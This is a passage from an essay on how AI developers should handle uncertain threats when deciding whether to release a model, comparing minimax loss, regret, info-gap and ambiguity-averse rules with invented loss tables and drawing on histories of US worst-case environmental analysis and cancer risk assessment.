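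### Who moves the boundary

An AI developer usually draws the boundary for its own product. Bengio and colleagues note that most AI risk management remains voluntary, although a few jurisdictions are turning parts of it into law. Under the EU code, the developer writes its own risk scenarios and decides how many it needs. It also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. It must justify the criteria and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of its framework within five business days of confirming it. That is more scrutiny than a purely voluntary policy receives, but it is still far from the nuclear arrangement, in which commissioners decide and the plant complies. (The code itself is voluntary too, as the experts who led the drafting say in a statement on a website of the Future of Life Institute.)

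One reason to leave developers some discretion is that they know their systems best. Another is that a regulator who fixed a list of attackers in 2024 would have missed a lot by 2026. The drawback is that the developer then draws the boundary itself, though it has the most to lose from a strict one.

The code requires signatories to reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months, and California requires large developers to review theirs at least as often. Signatories must act sooner if they have reason to think the framework has become inadequate, for example after a serious incident or near miss with their own system or a similar one. Because AI systems have improved quickly at hacking, these early reassessments may matter more than the annual ones. In each assessment, signatories must also consider how they expect to build their systems, and how they expect people to use them, over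 the following 12 months. They also estimate when they will have a system that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their systems has reached so far, which gives them some warning before the current limits become outdated.

Neither schedule helps with a threat that is just outside the boundary on the day of release, such as the biology start-up in METR's example. With little extra work, a developer can check for this by repeating the decision with the boundary a little further out. If it planned for an attacker with $1 million, it could ask what it would do if the attacker had $10 million. If the answer is the same, the exact position of the boundary matters little. If the answer changes, as it did when the state-backed group entered the earlier example, the developer should put its effort into justifying the boundary or choose the safer action. A developer that plans to publish the weights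 also has reason to draw its boundary further out from the start, because it can't correct a mistake later.

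## Why the worst imaginable model may not define a choice

Suppose a developer can release a system with light safeguards, release it with strict ones, or withhold it. The people who try to misuse it may be novices, a skilled group or a state team. The losses below are invented and, as before, include the benefits that users miss out on.

| Action | Novices | Skilled group | State team | Average loss | Greatest loss | Greatest regret |
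|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light safeguards | 0 | 60 | 150 | 6.9 | 150 | 100 |
| Strict safeguards | 10 | 20 | 70 | 11.5 | 70 | 20 |
| Withhold | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The average assumes a 90% chance of novices, a 9% chance of a skilled group and a 1% chance of a state team. Light safeguards do best on that average. Minimax loss is the rule of choosing the action whose greatest possible loss is smallest. Under that rule the developer withholds the system, because its loss from withholding can't exceed 50.

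Regret is the loss from an action minus the loss from the best action against the actual attacker. Against the state team, the loss is 70 with strict safeguards and 50 with withholding, which is the best action, so strict safeguards have a regret of 20. Their regret is 10 against novices and zero against the skilled group, so their greatest regret is 20. Withholding has a regret of 50 against novices, because light safeguards would have led to no loss. A developer who minimises the greatest regret therefore chooses strict safeguards.

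The three rules lead to three decisions because they express different attitudes to risk, which isn't a flaw. But the minimax loss decision also depends heavily on which actors the table includes, as in the earlier example. Without the state team, the greatest loss from strict safeguards falls to 20, and the rule selects them. A regulator that sets a boundary settles which actors to include. If a developer instead plans for "the worst imaginable model", that depends on the most extreme actor anyone can imagine.

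### When there is no worst attacker

To find the greatest loss, the developer needs a set of attackers to search through. Two teams that each listed every attacker they could imagine would produce different lists, and the more inventive team would make the same system look more dangerous.

The list may also have no worst member. If damage grows with the attacker's budget, someone can always describe a richer attacker who does more harm. Yakov Ben-Haim (2010), who developed info-gap theory for making decisions without probabilities, gives an example from forecasting. A growth rate may drift above its historical value by up to some fraction h. There is a worst case for any given h, but no worst case overall, because nobody has set a limit on h.

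Harm has a ceiling, since no attacker can kill more people than there are, so there is a maximum loss. But anyone who can imagine a released system causing human extinction can also imagine extinction after the developer withholds it, perhaps because thieves steal the weights or a rival releases something worse. Every action then has the same greatest loss, and the rule gives no reason to choose one over another.

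Suppose we add to the table an attacker who causes a loss of 500 whichever action the developer takes. Minimax loss then can't separate the three actions. The developer could break the tie by comparing the next-worst losses, which would lead back to withholding, but the tie is fragile. If access to the system would help defenders limit the damage slightly, the losses might be 500 with light safeguards, 502 with strict ones and 505 if the developer withholds the system. The minimax choice would then be light safeguards because of a 1% difference in an invented scenario, even though they lose 100 more than withholding against the state team.

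Readers of Shlegeris's essay on worst-case thinking ran into the same difficulty. One pointed out that brute-force search can be optimal in the worst case. If an adversary who knows your search order hides an object in one of a million places, it will be in the last place you look, so every order takes a million steps. A sensible order is then no better than a foolish one in the worst case, and to tell them apart you have to assume something about where objects usually are.

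Someone had called the worst case the second-simplest assumption anyone can make, after assuming that the problem never comes up. Another reader replied that assuming the worst usually makes machine-learning problems impossible. Suppose a program has to predict a sequence of zeros and ones, and an adversary who knows the program chooses each digit to be the opposite of its prediction. Any program will then be wrong every time. This reader accepted that researchers can assume the worst about one part of a problem, but they then have to choose which part. The choice is fairly simple in cryptography, where researchers have agreed that the eavesdropper reads every message but can't guess the key. Evaluators of AI systems haven't agreed on anything comparable.

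### The worst attacker depends on the defence

Even with a fixed list of attackers, there may be no single attacker who is worst for every defence. One of Shlegeris's readers compared this to sorting algorithms, which put a list in order. Insertion sort takes the items one at a time and moves each into place. For 1,000 items, it needs 999 comparisons if the list is already in order and 499,500 if the list is in reverse. A simple version of quicksort, which divides the list around its first item, needs 499,500 comparisons when the list is already in order. An ordered list is therefore the easiest input for insertion sort but among the hardest for this version of quicksort, so the worst input depends on the algorithm.

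Defences against misuse can differ in the same way. Suppose a filter on wording loses 80 against someone who rephrases requests and 20 against someone who opens many accounts, while account bans lose 20 against the first attacker and 80 against the second. Minimax loss can handle this because it considers each defence's greatest loss separately. But a red team that tests both defences against one "worst-case attacker" will mostly find out which defence that attacker happens to beat.

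If the developer can run only one of the two at a time, it may do better by choosing at random. With each defence on half the time, the average loss is 50 against either attacker, as long as the attackers have to pick a method without knowing which defence is on. Programmers protect quicksort similarly, by dividing the list around a random item so that no particular list is reliably slow to sort. But an attacker who can do anything imaginable would know which defence was on, and the loss would be 80 again.

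Finding the worst attacker also requires a way of ranking harms. Suppose one attack kills 60 people and does $100 million of damage, while another kills nobody and does $20 billion of damage. The second is worse unless we value preventing a death at more than about $330 million. Both would meet California's thresholds for a catastrophe without being ranked, because either enough casualties or enough damage is sufficient. But a developer looking for the worst attack has to rank them, and the ranking could change if the developer also considered how long the damage would last or whether anyone could repair it. Two careful teams could therefore agree on every fact about both attacks and still disagree about which is worse.

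### Catastrophes on every side

People often argue for caution by saying that a technology could lead to disaster. In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (2005), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson calls this a mere possibility argument, because it draws a conclusion about what to do from the mere fact that something can happen. He was writing about nanotechnology. Its critics feared mind control and self-replicating machines, while its enthusiasts promised cheap energy and the end of major diseases. Each side noticed how speculative the other's predictions were and played down the uncertainty in its own.

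Hansson doesn't think such arguments are always bad. If a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly made pistol and is about to pull the trigger for fun, we should warn them that it might be loaded, even if we have no reason to think it is. That warning is persuasive because the visitor gives up nothing by putting the pistol down. In the release example, however, the developer gives up benefits worth 50 to be equally safe.

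The trouble is that anyone can produce an unlimited number of these arguments. Almost anything we do might start a conflict that ends in war, and so might doing nothing. Hansson therefore proposes two tests:

- **Alternative effects.** Could the same action just as plausibly have an opposite effect that matters at least as much? Insect-sized flying robots might carry out attacks, but they might also gather intelligence that makes war less likely.
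- **Alternative causes.** Could the same harm just as plausibly happen without the action? Nanotechnology might widen the gap between rich and poor, but so might any other useful technology that got the money instead.

The claim "This release could lead to war" fails the test of alternative causes, because withholding the system could lead to war too. The claim "Someone could retrain these weights to help with weapons" passes more easily, because outsiders can't retrain weights that the developer has kept secret unless they steal them. The argument is therefore stronger for a developer with good security. The second claim still has to pass the test of alternative effects, since someone could also retrain the weights to help with vaccines.

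Hansson warns against reasoning only from possibilities that somebody has already mentioned, and against picking the ones that support what people already believed. Both mistakes apply directly to threat models. A red team with three hackers and no biologist could easily make the first.

Hansson's tests depend on judging whether one possibility is less plausible than another. He denies that this brings in probabilities indirectly, because two possibilities count as equal whenever nobody can tell which is more plausible. That is reasonable when both are pure speculation. But someone who rejects a harm because its opposite seems more plausible has compared their likelihoods, even without putting numbers on them. So the tests narrow the list by using a little of the information about likelihood that minimax loss leaves out.

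The same difficulty affects the precautionary principle, the idea that we should guard against serious harm without waiting for proof. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* describes a well-known objection that strong versions forbid the very precautions they require, because those precautions can also cause harm. If we have to avoid anything that might be catastrophic, and both action and inaction might be, every option is ruled out.

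The usual answer is that precaution requires a realistic possibility of harm. According to Hopster, scholars who disagree about much else in this debate agree on this. But someone still has to decide which possibilities are realistic. In *What's the worst case?*, the philosopher Gregor Betz uses climate change as his main example to examine how scientists could justify calling an outcome possible when they can't give it a probability. They could miss a real catastrophe if they count only outcomes they have shown to be consistent with what they know, but the list would be endless if they count everything they haven't ruled out.

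To escape this dilemma, *Varieties of Possibility* (Betz, 2009) suggests distinguishing kinds of possibility. For an AI system, we might separate what testers have made it do, what nobody has ruled out, and what we know can't happen. For example, OpenAI's researchers showed how well a retrained gpt-oss could answer questions about biology. Nobody has ruled out that a different training method would make its answers much better. We can rule out that the system will supply a terrorist with enriched uranium. These categories make a threat model easier to read, but they don't settle how much weight the second one deserves, and Betz accepts that his scheme casts doubt on the standard rules for making decisions.

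### The US rule on worst-case analysis

US federal agencies must publish an environmental impact statement before a major project that would significantly affect the environment. For several years, they also had to include an analysis of the worst case, with no stated limit. The Council on Environmental Quality (August 1985), the White House body that oversees these statements, explained why it wanted to drop the worst-case requirement.

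The Council had introduced the worst-case requirement in 1978 for cases where important information was missing. An agency that couldn't obtain the information, or could do so only at an exorbitant cost, had to include a worst-case analysis and say how probable the worst case was. The Council didn't explain in the official record why it chose this method, but the aim was apparently to stop agencies from treating an unknown harm as no harm.

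In 1983 the Council proposed that agencies should have to analyse a possible harm only if it passed an initial threshold of probability. *Don't Gut Worst Case Analysis* objected that an agency that can't find out what a project will do, or won't pay to, should at least look at the worst that might happen before going ahead. Others worried that agencies would stop analysing unlikely but severe harms, and the Council withdrew the proposal.

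It then asked for views on the whole requirement and received 161 responses, most of which described problems with it. Many said the inquiry had no limit, because anyone can make a worst case worse by adding another variable. Paul Slovic, who studies how people perceive risk, wrote that the rule had no visible connection to the fields that study uncertainty. He was not surprised that "no one knows how to do a worst case analysis".

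The Council was also unhappy with how courts applied the rule. In 1984 a federal appeals court ordered the Bureau of Land Management to prepare a worst-case analysis that assumed some herbicides it used in forests cause cancer in people. The Bureau argued that this would be guesswork, because no credible data showed that the herbicides could cause cancer at any dose. The Council sided with the Bureau and said that such conjecture helps neither decision-makers nor the public.

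This case fits the general objection less well than the Council suggested. The court asked the Bureau to work out the consequences of one harmful assumption that nobody had disproved. An agency can do that, and the court didn't ask for an endless series of worse scenarios. The dispute was about how much evidence a possibility needs before an agency has to take it seriously.

The Council on Environmental Quality (1986) withdrew the requirement in April 1986, saying it could breed "endless hypothesis and speculation". Agencies still had to disclose what they didn't know, explain why it mattered, summarise the credible scientific evidence, and evaluate the likely effects using methods that scientists generally accept. The new rule also covered unlikely catastrophes, provided the analysis had credible scientific support and wasn't pure conjecture.

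Some people suspected that agencies had resisted worst-case analysis because they didn't want to admit the harm their projects might do. The Council answered that it considered the analysis flawed, not impossible, which is a weaker claim than Slovic's. Business and industry also sent 81 of the 184 comments on the proposed change, compared with 30 from public interest groups, so some of the criticism came from organisations with projects to protect. But their interest in the outcome doesn't invalidate the complaint that a worst case can always be made worse, which is sound.

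The new rule shifted the argument to what "credible" meant. The Council declined to define the word narrowly, because the rule had to cover so many kinds of project, and did not require a particular method such as risk assessment. Agencies no longer had to state how probable the effects were, although the Council encouraged them to include reliable figures. This approach works best in fields with settled methods, such as toxicology. An AI developer who followed it could dismiss almost any new kind of attack as conjecture, because scientists have few accepted methods for predicting one.

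The Supreme Court considered the change in 1989, in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens*. The Forest Service had approved a ski resort in Washington State, and an appeals court had told it to prepare a worst-case analysis of the effects on local mule deer. The appeals court thought the old rule had only written down what judges already required, so the Council couldn't abolish the duty by withdrawing the rule. The Supreme Court disagreed because earlier cases had required agencies to describe uncertain harms, but not to analyze the worst case. It also found that the Council had given good reasons for the change.

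The Court said that the old rule might well have been a permissible way to apply the law, and it did not hold that a worst case is meaningless. Some worst cases also have an obvious limit, since a project can't destroy more than 100% of a deer herd. The Court mentioned that outcome, observing that this law would have let the Forest Service approve the resort despite losing every deer, as long as the agency had looked at the consequences first.

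That is also why the American experience is only partial evidence about minimax loss. Agencies had to describe the worst case, but they did not have to choose the project with the least bad worst case. Their difficulties show that it is hard to describe a worst case with no limits, which anyone using minimax loss has to do. Neither version of the rule is still in force. Following a presidential order, the Council removed all its regulations on these statements, and Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made the removal final in January 2026.

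### Replacing the worst case

Decision theorists have several ways to stay cautious without assuming an unlimited worst case. In info-gap theory, the developer sets the greatest loss it can accept, then asks how far things can go wrong before each action's loss exceeds that limit.

Suppose light safeguards result in a loss of 40 for every million dollars in the attacker's budget, strict safeguards result in a loss of 10 per million, and withholding always results in a loss of 50. If the developer can accept a loss of 40, light safeguards are acceptable for attacker budgets up to $1 million, strict safeguards are acceptable up to $4 million, and withholding is never acceptable. Strict safeguards are therefore the most robust choice, and the developer can choose them without deciding how rich an attacker could be. If the developer can accept a loss of 50, withholding becomes the most robust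 choice because it is acceptable for any budget. The decision depends on the acceptable loss, which a developer ought to state anyway, though SaferAI found that few did so clearly.

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler took a different approach in 1989. In their theory, a decision maker who can't settle on one set of probabilities keeps several, calculates the average loss under each, and judges an action by the highest of these averages. If P is the collection of probability assignments, the developer chooses a to minimise

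max over p in P of Σ p(b) L(a, b).

In the release example, suppose the chance of a skilled group stays at 9%, the chance of a state team, s, is anything from zero up to some limit, and novices make up the rest. The average loss is 5.4 + 150s with light safeguards, 10.9 + 60s with strict ones, and 50 if the developer withholds the system. Both release options have their highest average loss when s is at its limit. Comparing the options by their highest average loss, light safeguards are best if the limit is below about 6%, strict ones if it is between 6% and 65%, and withholding if it is higher. This improves on minimax loss because a developer who thinks a state attack is unlikely, but can't say exactly how unlikely, doesn't have to act as if it were certain.

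But the developer still has to choose the limit. In a classic example of this kind of uncertainty, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. We know the chance of drawing a black ball is between zero and two-thirds because we know how many balls are red and how many are not. Nobody knows the equivalent facts about attackers. Gilboa and Schmeidler showed that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain conditions behaves as if they had such a collection of probabilities, but their result doesn't determine which collection a developer should use.

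Limiting the probabilities doesn't limit the losses either. Suppose an imagined attacker would cause a loss of a million under either kind of release, and the developer can't exclude a 0.01% chance of this. This adds up to 100 to the average loss for both, so withholding the model again comes out ahead. The same happens at lower probabilities if the imagined loss grows faster than the probability falls.

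### Letting the data set the limit

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, who study how governments and investors should act when they distrust their own models, use data to decide which alternatives to take seriously. They start from the model that seems best and guard against others that would be hard to distinguish from it with the available data. They measure this by how often a statistical test would pick the wrong model of the two. A test that is wrong half the time is no better than a coin toss. If the test is almost never wrong, the data would already have ruled out the alternative, so there is no need to plan for it.

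This could help a developer choose λ, the number that controls how far the penalised worst case discussed earlier may stray from the developer's own probabilities. The method works well with plenty of data, but severe attacks are too rare to provide it. Consider the two rates compared earlier, the developer's best guess of one attack per century and a proposed alternative of three. With ten years of records, the best test for telling them apart is to choose the higher rate if any attack has occurred and the lower rate otherwise. Averaged over the two rates, this test is wrong 42% of the time. Even with a hundred years of records, the average error would be 23%.

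With a cut-off of 10%, a developer with ten years of records would have to prepare for rates of more than 20 attacks per century, and one with no records for any rate. So the method sets the tightest limits for the developers who need them least, and it leaves the worst case unlimited for a new kind of attack.

The size of the losses can also be a problem. Suppose there is a 1/4 chance of losing 2, a 1/16 chance of losing 4, a 1/64 chance of losing 8, and so on forever. The average loss is only 1 (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ...). But the penalised worst case is infinite for every value of λ, because the formula raises e to the power of the loss, which grows much faster than the probabilities shrink.

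Nagaraj and Lee face a version of this problem in their work on AI agents in finance. Their worst-case stress test gives a finite answer only if something cuts off the largest sudden losses, and in their model prevention does this. If a bank never gives its AI agents the ability to make a certain irreversible transfer, the calculation no longer includes the loss from that transfer. A developer can therefore sometimes build a boundary rather than just assume one.

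### Quantiles, regret and conditions for caution

Engineers who run large websites might require that 99% of requests finish within a fifth of a second, but they rarely plan for the slowest response imaginable. Their requirement sets a limit on a quantile, which exists even when losses have no maximum, so it avoids the problem of having no worst case.

In the release example, light safeguards have the smallest loss at the 80th percentile, strict ones at the 95th, and withholding at the 99.5th. The developer therefore has to choose a percentile and needs rough probabilities to calculate it. A website operator can measure millions of requests, but the 1% chance of a state team is a guess. A percentile also doesn't reflect the size of the losses beyond it. If the state team's damage under strict safeguards rose from 70 to 70,000, the 95th percentile would still be 20.

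Regret excludes harms that would happen whatever the developer did. The attacker who causes a loss of 500 under every action adds no regret to any of them, so strict safeguards are still the best choice. In this respect, minimising regret resembles Hansson's test of alternative causes. Minimising regret doesn't help with an imagined attacker who makes one action much worse than another, because regret then has no upper limit either.

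Regret also depends on which actions are available. Suppose a fourth option is an expensive programme that gives the system only to national cyber defenders. It loses 90 against novices or a skilled group, but nothing against a state team. The best possible loss against the state team is now zero instead of 50, so the greatest regret of strict safeguards rises from 20 to 70. Withholding still has a greatest regret of 50, and the new programme has one of 90. Adding the programme therefore changes the recommended choice to withholding the system, even though the programme itself is rejected.

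Some people accept that the answer can depend on which options are listed, since a new option can show that choosing an old one would waste an opportunity. For a release decision, this dependence is a serious weakness, because a developer could change the answer by adding or leaving out options it never meant to use.

Regret works better for decisions that people repeat. One of Shlegeris's readers noted that although nobody can predict well in the worst case, it is sensible to aim for low regret there. Suppose a monitoring team has ten detection rules, uses one each day, and can see afterwards how each would have done. If the loss on any day is between 0 and 1, there are methods of choosing at random, with more weight on rules that have done well, whose expected total loss over T days exceeds that of the best single rule by at most

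√(T ln 10 / 2).

Over 1,000 days that is about 34, even if an adversary sets the losses, as long as it can't see each day's random choice in advance. The guarantee doesn't ensure that the best of the ten rules is any good. It also requires many rounds with feedback, whereas a developer publishes a system's weights only once.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner kept the minimax rule but restricted when to use it. Drawing on John Rawls, he argued in 2006 that it makes sense when we have no reliable probabilities, care little about doing better than the outcome we can guarantee, and could face unacceptable outcomes if we chose differently. The threats must also be realistic.

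In the release example, withholding the system guarantees a loss of no more than 50. Strict safeguards would reduce that loss by 40 against novices and by 30 against a skilled group, and their worst loss is 70, only 20 higher. Gardiner's conditions don't support withholding the system unless a loss of 70 is unacceptable in a way that 50 isn't. They probably would support withholding it if the state team could cause a loss of 7,000 under strict safeguards.

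These conditions turn the unlimited worst case into a bounded one, mainly through the word "realistic". In *Five charges against the precautionary principle*, Sandin, Peterson and colleagues answer the charge of vagueness by arguing that the principle is no more ill-defined than other decision rules, and that people can make it precise through elaboration and practice. That is fair, since a developer who averages losses also has to decide which threats to include. But a developer who follows the precautionary principle has to settle which threats are realistic before the first test, because a single unrealistic attacker can change the decision.

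## Whether overestimating costs justifies a pessimistic model

A developer can decide which threats are realistic and still not know how much harm they would do. People often deal with this by arguing as follows:

1. We don't know how much harm this release would cause.
2. Underestimating the harm would be worse than overestimating it.
3. So we should assume the pessimistic behaviour model.

The first two claims are often true, and both are good reasons for some caution. But the second is about the consequences of mistakes, so it can justify a precaution against an unlikely attack without being evidence that the attack is likely.

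The word "conservative" makes it easy to confuse a cautious prediction with a cautious decision. A forecaster who is conservative about next year's AI systems predicts modest progress, because they want firm evidence before predicting more. A developer can consistently make the same prediction and still prepare for rapid progress, which is the conservative safety plan.

### Why uncertainty raises the expected cost

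Radon is a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground. In *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative?*, Finkel describes a sample of 5,000 homes in Pennsylvania with an average level of about 10 picocuries per litre. Only about one home in five was above that level, because a few homes with very high levels pulled up the average.

The damage from attacks probably has a similar shape, because it can't fall below zero but can be many times the usual amount. Analysts often describe such a quantity with a lognormal distribution, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. If σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm, then

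mean = median × e^(σ²/2).

With σ = 1.5, the mean is about three times the median. If a developer thinks the damage is equally likely to be above or below $10 million, the expected damage is about $31 million. The most likely value is only about $1 million. A developer who asks an expert for a "best guess" therefore needs to know which of these figures the expert means.

The effect grows with the uncertainty. The mean is 13% above the median when σ = 0.5 and 23 times the median when σ = 2.5. So uncertainty alone can justify using a higher figure, even for someone who only wants to get the average right.

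Nichols and Zeckhauser, in *The Perils of Prudence* (1986), agree with this part of the argument, although they criticise US regulators for exaggerating health risks. In their example, a chemical has a 90% chance of causing cancer in 1 person in 100,000 and a 10% chance of causing it in 1 in 10,000. They want regulators to use the average, about 2 in 100,000, which is almost twice the most likely figure but only a fifth of the highest.

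A system's benefits can be skewed too. If it has a small chance of greatly speeding up drug discovery, the most likely benefit understates the expected loss from withholding it.

### When an unlikely attack justifies a precaution

Leaving the state team out of the release example shows the effect of unequal errors. Light safeguards then have a loss of 0 against novices and 60 against a skilled group, while strict safeguards have losses of 10 and 20. If p is the probability of a skilled group, the expected loss is 60p with light safeguards and 10 + 10p with strict ones. Strict safeguards are better when p is above 20%.

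In general, let F be the extra loss from taking a precaution that turns out to be unnecessary, and let M be the extra loss from leaving it out when it was needed. The precaution is worthwhile when the probability of needing it is above

F / (F + M).

Here F is 10 and M is 40, so the break-even probability is 20%. It would be 5% if M were 190 and 1% if M were 990. A developer who thinks an attack is very unlikely can therefore still have good reason to prepare for it.

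The developer has to show that M is larger than F, though, because precautions carry their own risks, as Sunstein argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). But people can also exaggerate the costs of caution. In 1974 an industry study claimed that a US limit on workers' exposure to vinyl chloride would force makers of PVC plastic to raise prices by about 80% or shut down. By April 1975 the main producers expected a rise of only about 5%, according to Finkel in *Is Risk Assessment Really Too Conservative?* (1989).

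### Counting the same caution twice

Suppose the evidence supports a 5% chance of a skilled group. The expected loss is then 3 with light safeguards and 10.5 with strict ones, so the developer should choose light safeguards. Now suppose an analyst raises the 5% to 25% as a precaution. The calculated loss becomes 15 with light safeguards and 12.5 with strict ones, so the developer chooses strict safeguards. If 5% was right, this choice has an expected loss 7.5 higher than necessary.

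This is a mistake because the losses already include the greater harm from missing an attack. Raising the probability from 5% to 25% affects the choice in the same way as keeping it at 5% and raising M, the loss from a missed attack, from 40 to about 253. A developer who thinks a missed attack would be that harmful should change M, because colleagues and regulators can then see the claim and dispute it. Changing the probability instead makes a judgement about values look like a finding about attackers.

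Nichols and Zeckhauser make the same argument about schools. If we care more about helping poor pupils learn to read, we should give their progress more weight when we compare reading programmes, rather than pretend that their programme works better than it does. Similarly, many people would pay $200 to insure a $100,000 house against a 1-in-1,000 chance of fire, although the expected loss is $100. They would pay extra because losing the house would be so bad for them, even though they don't expect it to burn down.

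Assuming the worst can even increase the risk. Nichols and Zeckhauser imagine someone choosing between two chemicals. Each year of exposure to chemical A has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing cancer. Chemical B is probably harmless, but there is a 5% chance that its risk is 1 in 1,000. Someone who assumes the worst about both will choose A, even though B's expected risk is 1 in 20,000, half that of A. A developer could make this mistake by keeping an old system with a known rate of misuse when its replacement is probably much safer but less well understood.

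Some people would still choose A on behalf of a whole population. Among a million people, A would cause 100 cancers a year, while B would cause either none or 1,000. Nichols and Zeckhauser doubt that 1,000 deaths in one incident are worse than 1,000 separate deaths. Their doubt is less convincing for the most severe attacks, which could destroy the hospitals and governments that survivors would depend on. But they are right that anyone who thinks a single large disaster is worse should count it as a larger loss without changing its estimated probability.

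Inflated estimates also make honest ones harder to use. Nichols and Zeckhauser expect that officials who know assessors exaggerate will discount their estimates. If a safety team multiplies its estimates by five and its managers learn to divide them by five, the managers will also divide the estimates of a team that didn't exaggerate.

Some estimates are too low, so raising one isn't always exaggeration. If better tools usually raise a system's success rate from 10% to about 15%, a developer who has tested it only with basic tools should use 15%. But if the developer uses 25% in case an attacker finds even better tools, and also lowers the success rate at which it would restrict the system for the same reason, it has counted that possibility twice.

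Finkel defends some high estimates. He points out that using a 95th percentile, a figure with a 5% chance of being too low, reflects a judgement that underestimating is 19 times as bad as overestimating. This matches the break-even formula, since 1/(1 + 19) is 5%. He also mentions the problem of a newspaper seller deciding how many copies to order. If each lost sale costs the seller $4 and each unsold paper costs $1, the seller should order enough to have an 80% chance of meeting demand. That order is sensible but would be a bad forecast of average sales. If the printer mistook it for a forecast and added a margin, the seller would usually have far too many papers.

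A developer choosing which attacker to test against is in a similar position to the seller. It can test against an attacker with $10 million because the protection is worth having, without claiming that such an attacker is likely. But when it estimates how many such attackers exist, it is making a forecast and should try to be accurate.

### How cautious assumptions multiply

Most estimates of harm multiply several quantities. Nichols and Zeckhauser calculate that if an assessor sets each of five factors at twice its expected value, the result is 2⁵, or 32, times the expected harm. In *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*, Bogen (1994) also calls this "creeping safety".

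The same thing happens with percentiles. Suppose an analyst estimates the annual damage from an attack by multiplying the number of attackers, attacks per attacker, victims per attack, machines per victim and cost per machine. Assume that these factors are independent and lognormal with the same spread, and that the analyst uses the 95th percentile for each.

On the logarithmic scale, each of these values is 1.645σ above the median, so their sum is 5 × 1.645σ above the median total. Because independent errors partly cancel out, the standard deviation of the total is only √5 × σ. The combined estimate is therefore 1.645 × √5, or about 3.68, standard deviations above the median. That is roughly the 99.99th percentile, so the real damage would exceed it only about once in 8,500 cases. If σ is 0.5, the 95th percentile of each factor is about twice its mean, so the final estimate is again about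 32 times the expected damage.

Critics of cautious estimates sometimes multiply together the 5% chances that each of five estimates is too low, and conclude that the real value has only a 1-in-3-million chance of being higher than the combined estimate. Finkel objects that this counts only the cases where all five estimates are too low. One estimate that is far too low can outweigh four that are slightly too high.

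The factors may also depend on one another, since an attacker with more money can probably make more attempts and do more damage in each. If all five factors always rose and fell together, five 95th percentiles would give exactly the 95th percentile of the total. Real threat models probably fall somewhere between independence and this case, so a developer can't tell how cautious a combined estimate is without looking at how the factors are related.

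Evaluators can also build caution into tests of AI systems at several points. In 2024, METR published an example protocol for testing whether systems could carry out harmful tasks by themselves. Evaluators adjust the system's score for improvements that further elicitation or training might bring, then compare the result with the lowest capability level at which a system could plausibly be dangerous. They also set an acceptable probability of catastrophe, such as less than 0.1% for the next few increases in scale. Developers can reasonably add a safety margin at each step, but if they add one at every step, they may not know how large the total margin is.

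The EPA had this problem with its rules for cleaning up hazardous waste sites. *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments* explains that the agency had already decided how cautious to be: after a clean-up, no more than 5% to 10% of the people who might be exposed should face a cancer risk above its goal. Its guidance to assessors then specified methods and exposure figures that distorted this decision.

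### The argument over cancer risks

Nichols and Zeckhauser were mainly worried that exaggerating some risks more than others would put them in the wrong order. Suppose substance A is twice as dangerous as substance B, but assessors overestimate A's risk by a factor of two and B's by a factor of ten. B will then look two and a half times as dangerous as A. If regulators ban B and people switch to A, more people will be harmed.

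In 1985 the EPA tightened its limit on lead in petrol. It estimated that a sharp reduction would leave 150,000 fewer children with potentially hazardous levels of lead in their blood and might prevent 5,000 deaths a year among middle-aged men. Critics warned that refiners would replace the lead with benzene, which causes cancer. The EPA based its benzene estimate on workers exposed to more than 1,000 times the concentration in ordinary air, and assumed that the risk falls in proportion to the dose. For lead, it counted only effects documented at or near current levels. Its estimate of deaths covered only white men aged 40 to 59, because the data were best for that group.

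In this case the difference in method didn't affect the decision, because even the cautious estimate was fewer than four cancers a year from benzene at petrol stations. Further analysis suggested that the rule would probably reduce benzene emissions overall. But a developer could easily make a similar comparison, weighing worst-case assumptions about biological weapons against only the well-documented benefits to medical research.

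Finkel accepts that uneven caution can distort priorities, but he thinks assessors who use central estimates also often rank risks wrongly. He also denies that the standard methods always overestimate risk. An estimate of vinyl chloride's risk based on animals given high doses was nine times lower than one based on low-dose data. Assessors also commonly left out indirect exposure, such as breathing in chemicals that evaporate from a hot shower, and some people's greater susceptibility to cancer. An estimate that is too high at one step may partly make up for something missing elsewhere.

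Finkel's best evidence is a comparison of 23 substances with data on both animals and people. On average, the estimates from animals were about right for people, though some were far too high and others far too low. He expects critics to object that the comparison leaves out substances that cause cancer in animals but have never been shown to cause it in people. That gap is serious because the estimates for those substances are the most likely to be exaggerated. AI evaluators don't have even 23 cases in which they could compare a predicted rate of severe misuse with the real one.

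The two sides also disagreed about how to treat a possible risk of zero. According to a Cato Institute article, the true risk is as likely to be at the lower bound, which may be zero, as at the upper bound. Finkel had already answered a similar claim by arguing that tests on animals often show enough extra tumours that the risk could be zero only if the result was a fluke.

When uncertainty is very wide, even a 95th-percentile estimate, which has only a 5% chance of being too low, can understate the expected harm because rare extreme values raise the average so much. Finkel considers three lognormal factors, each uncertain by a factor of 100 in either direction. As he defines that uncertainty, the mean of their product is about four times its 95th percentile.

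Finkel's objection to averaging rival theories is less convincing. He compares it to treating half a chance of a loaf of bread as half a loaf. If a chemical is harmless below a certain dose under one theory but not under another, no chemical matches the average of the two, which is a good reason not to present the average as a description of the chemical. But a regulator has to choose a limit before anyone knows which theory is right, and it can calculate the loss under each theory and average the losses. A developer who isn't sure whether a system can help a novice make a weapon can do the same without describing the system as partly helpful.

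Nichols and Zeckhauser's proposal is fairly close to Finkel's. Nichols and Zeckhauser want scientists to report several estimates with the probability that each is correct, and policy makers to use the mean. They admit that, for now, many of these probabilities would have to come from experts' judgement. Finkel wants the full range of possible values with their probabilities, and wants society to choose openly how cautious to be.

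Finkel's warning about omissions is probably the point most relevant to AI, because exaggerating the threat from listed attackers is a poor way to guard against an unlisted one. A developer that doubles its estimate of hacking risk may spend more on blocking malware requests, which won't help if the real problem is a biology start-up that publishes a dangerous modified version of the model. A developer that wants a margin for attackers it hasn't thought of should add one separately and explain what precautions the margin is meant to support.

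### When the baseline is too high

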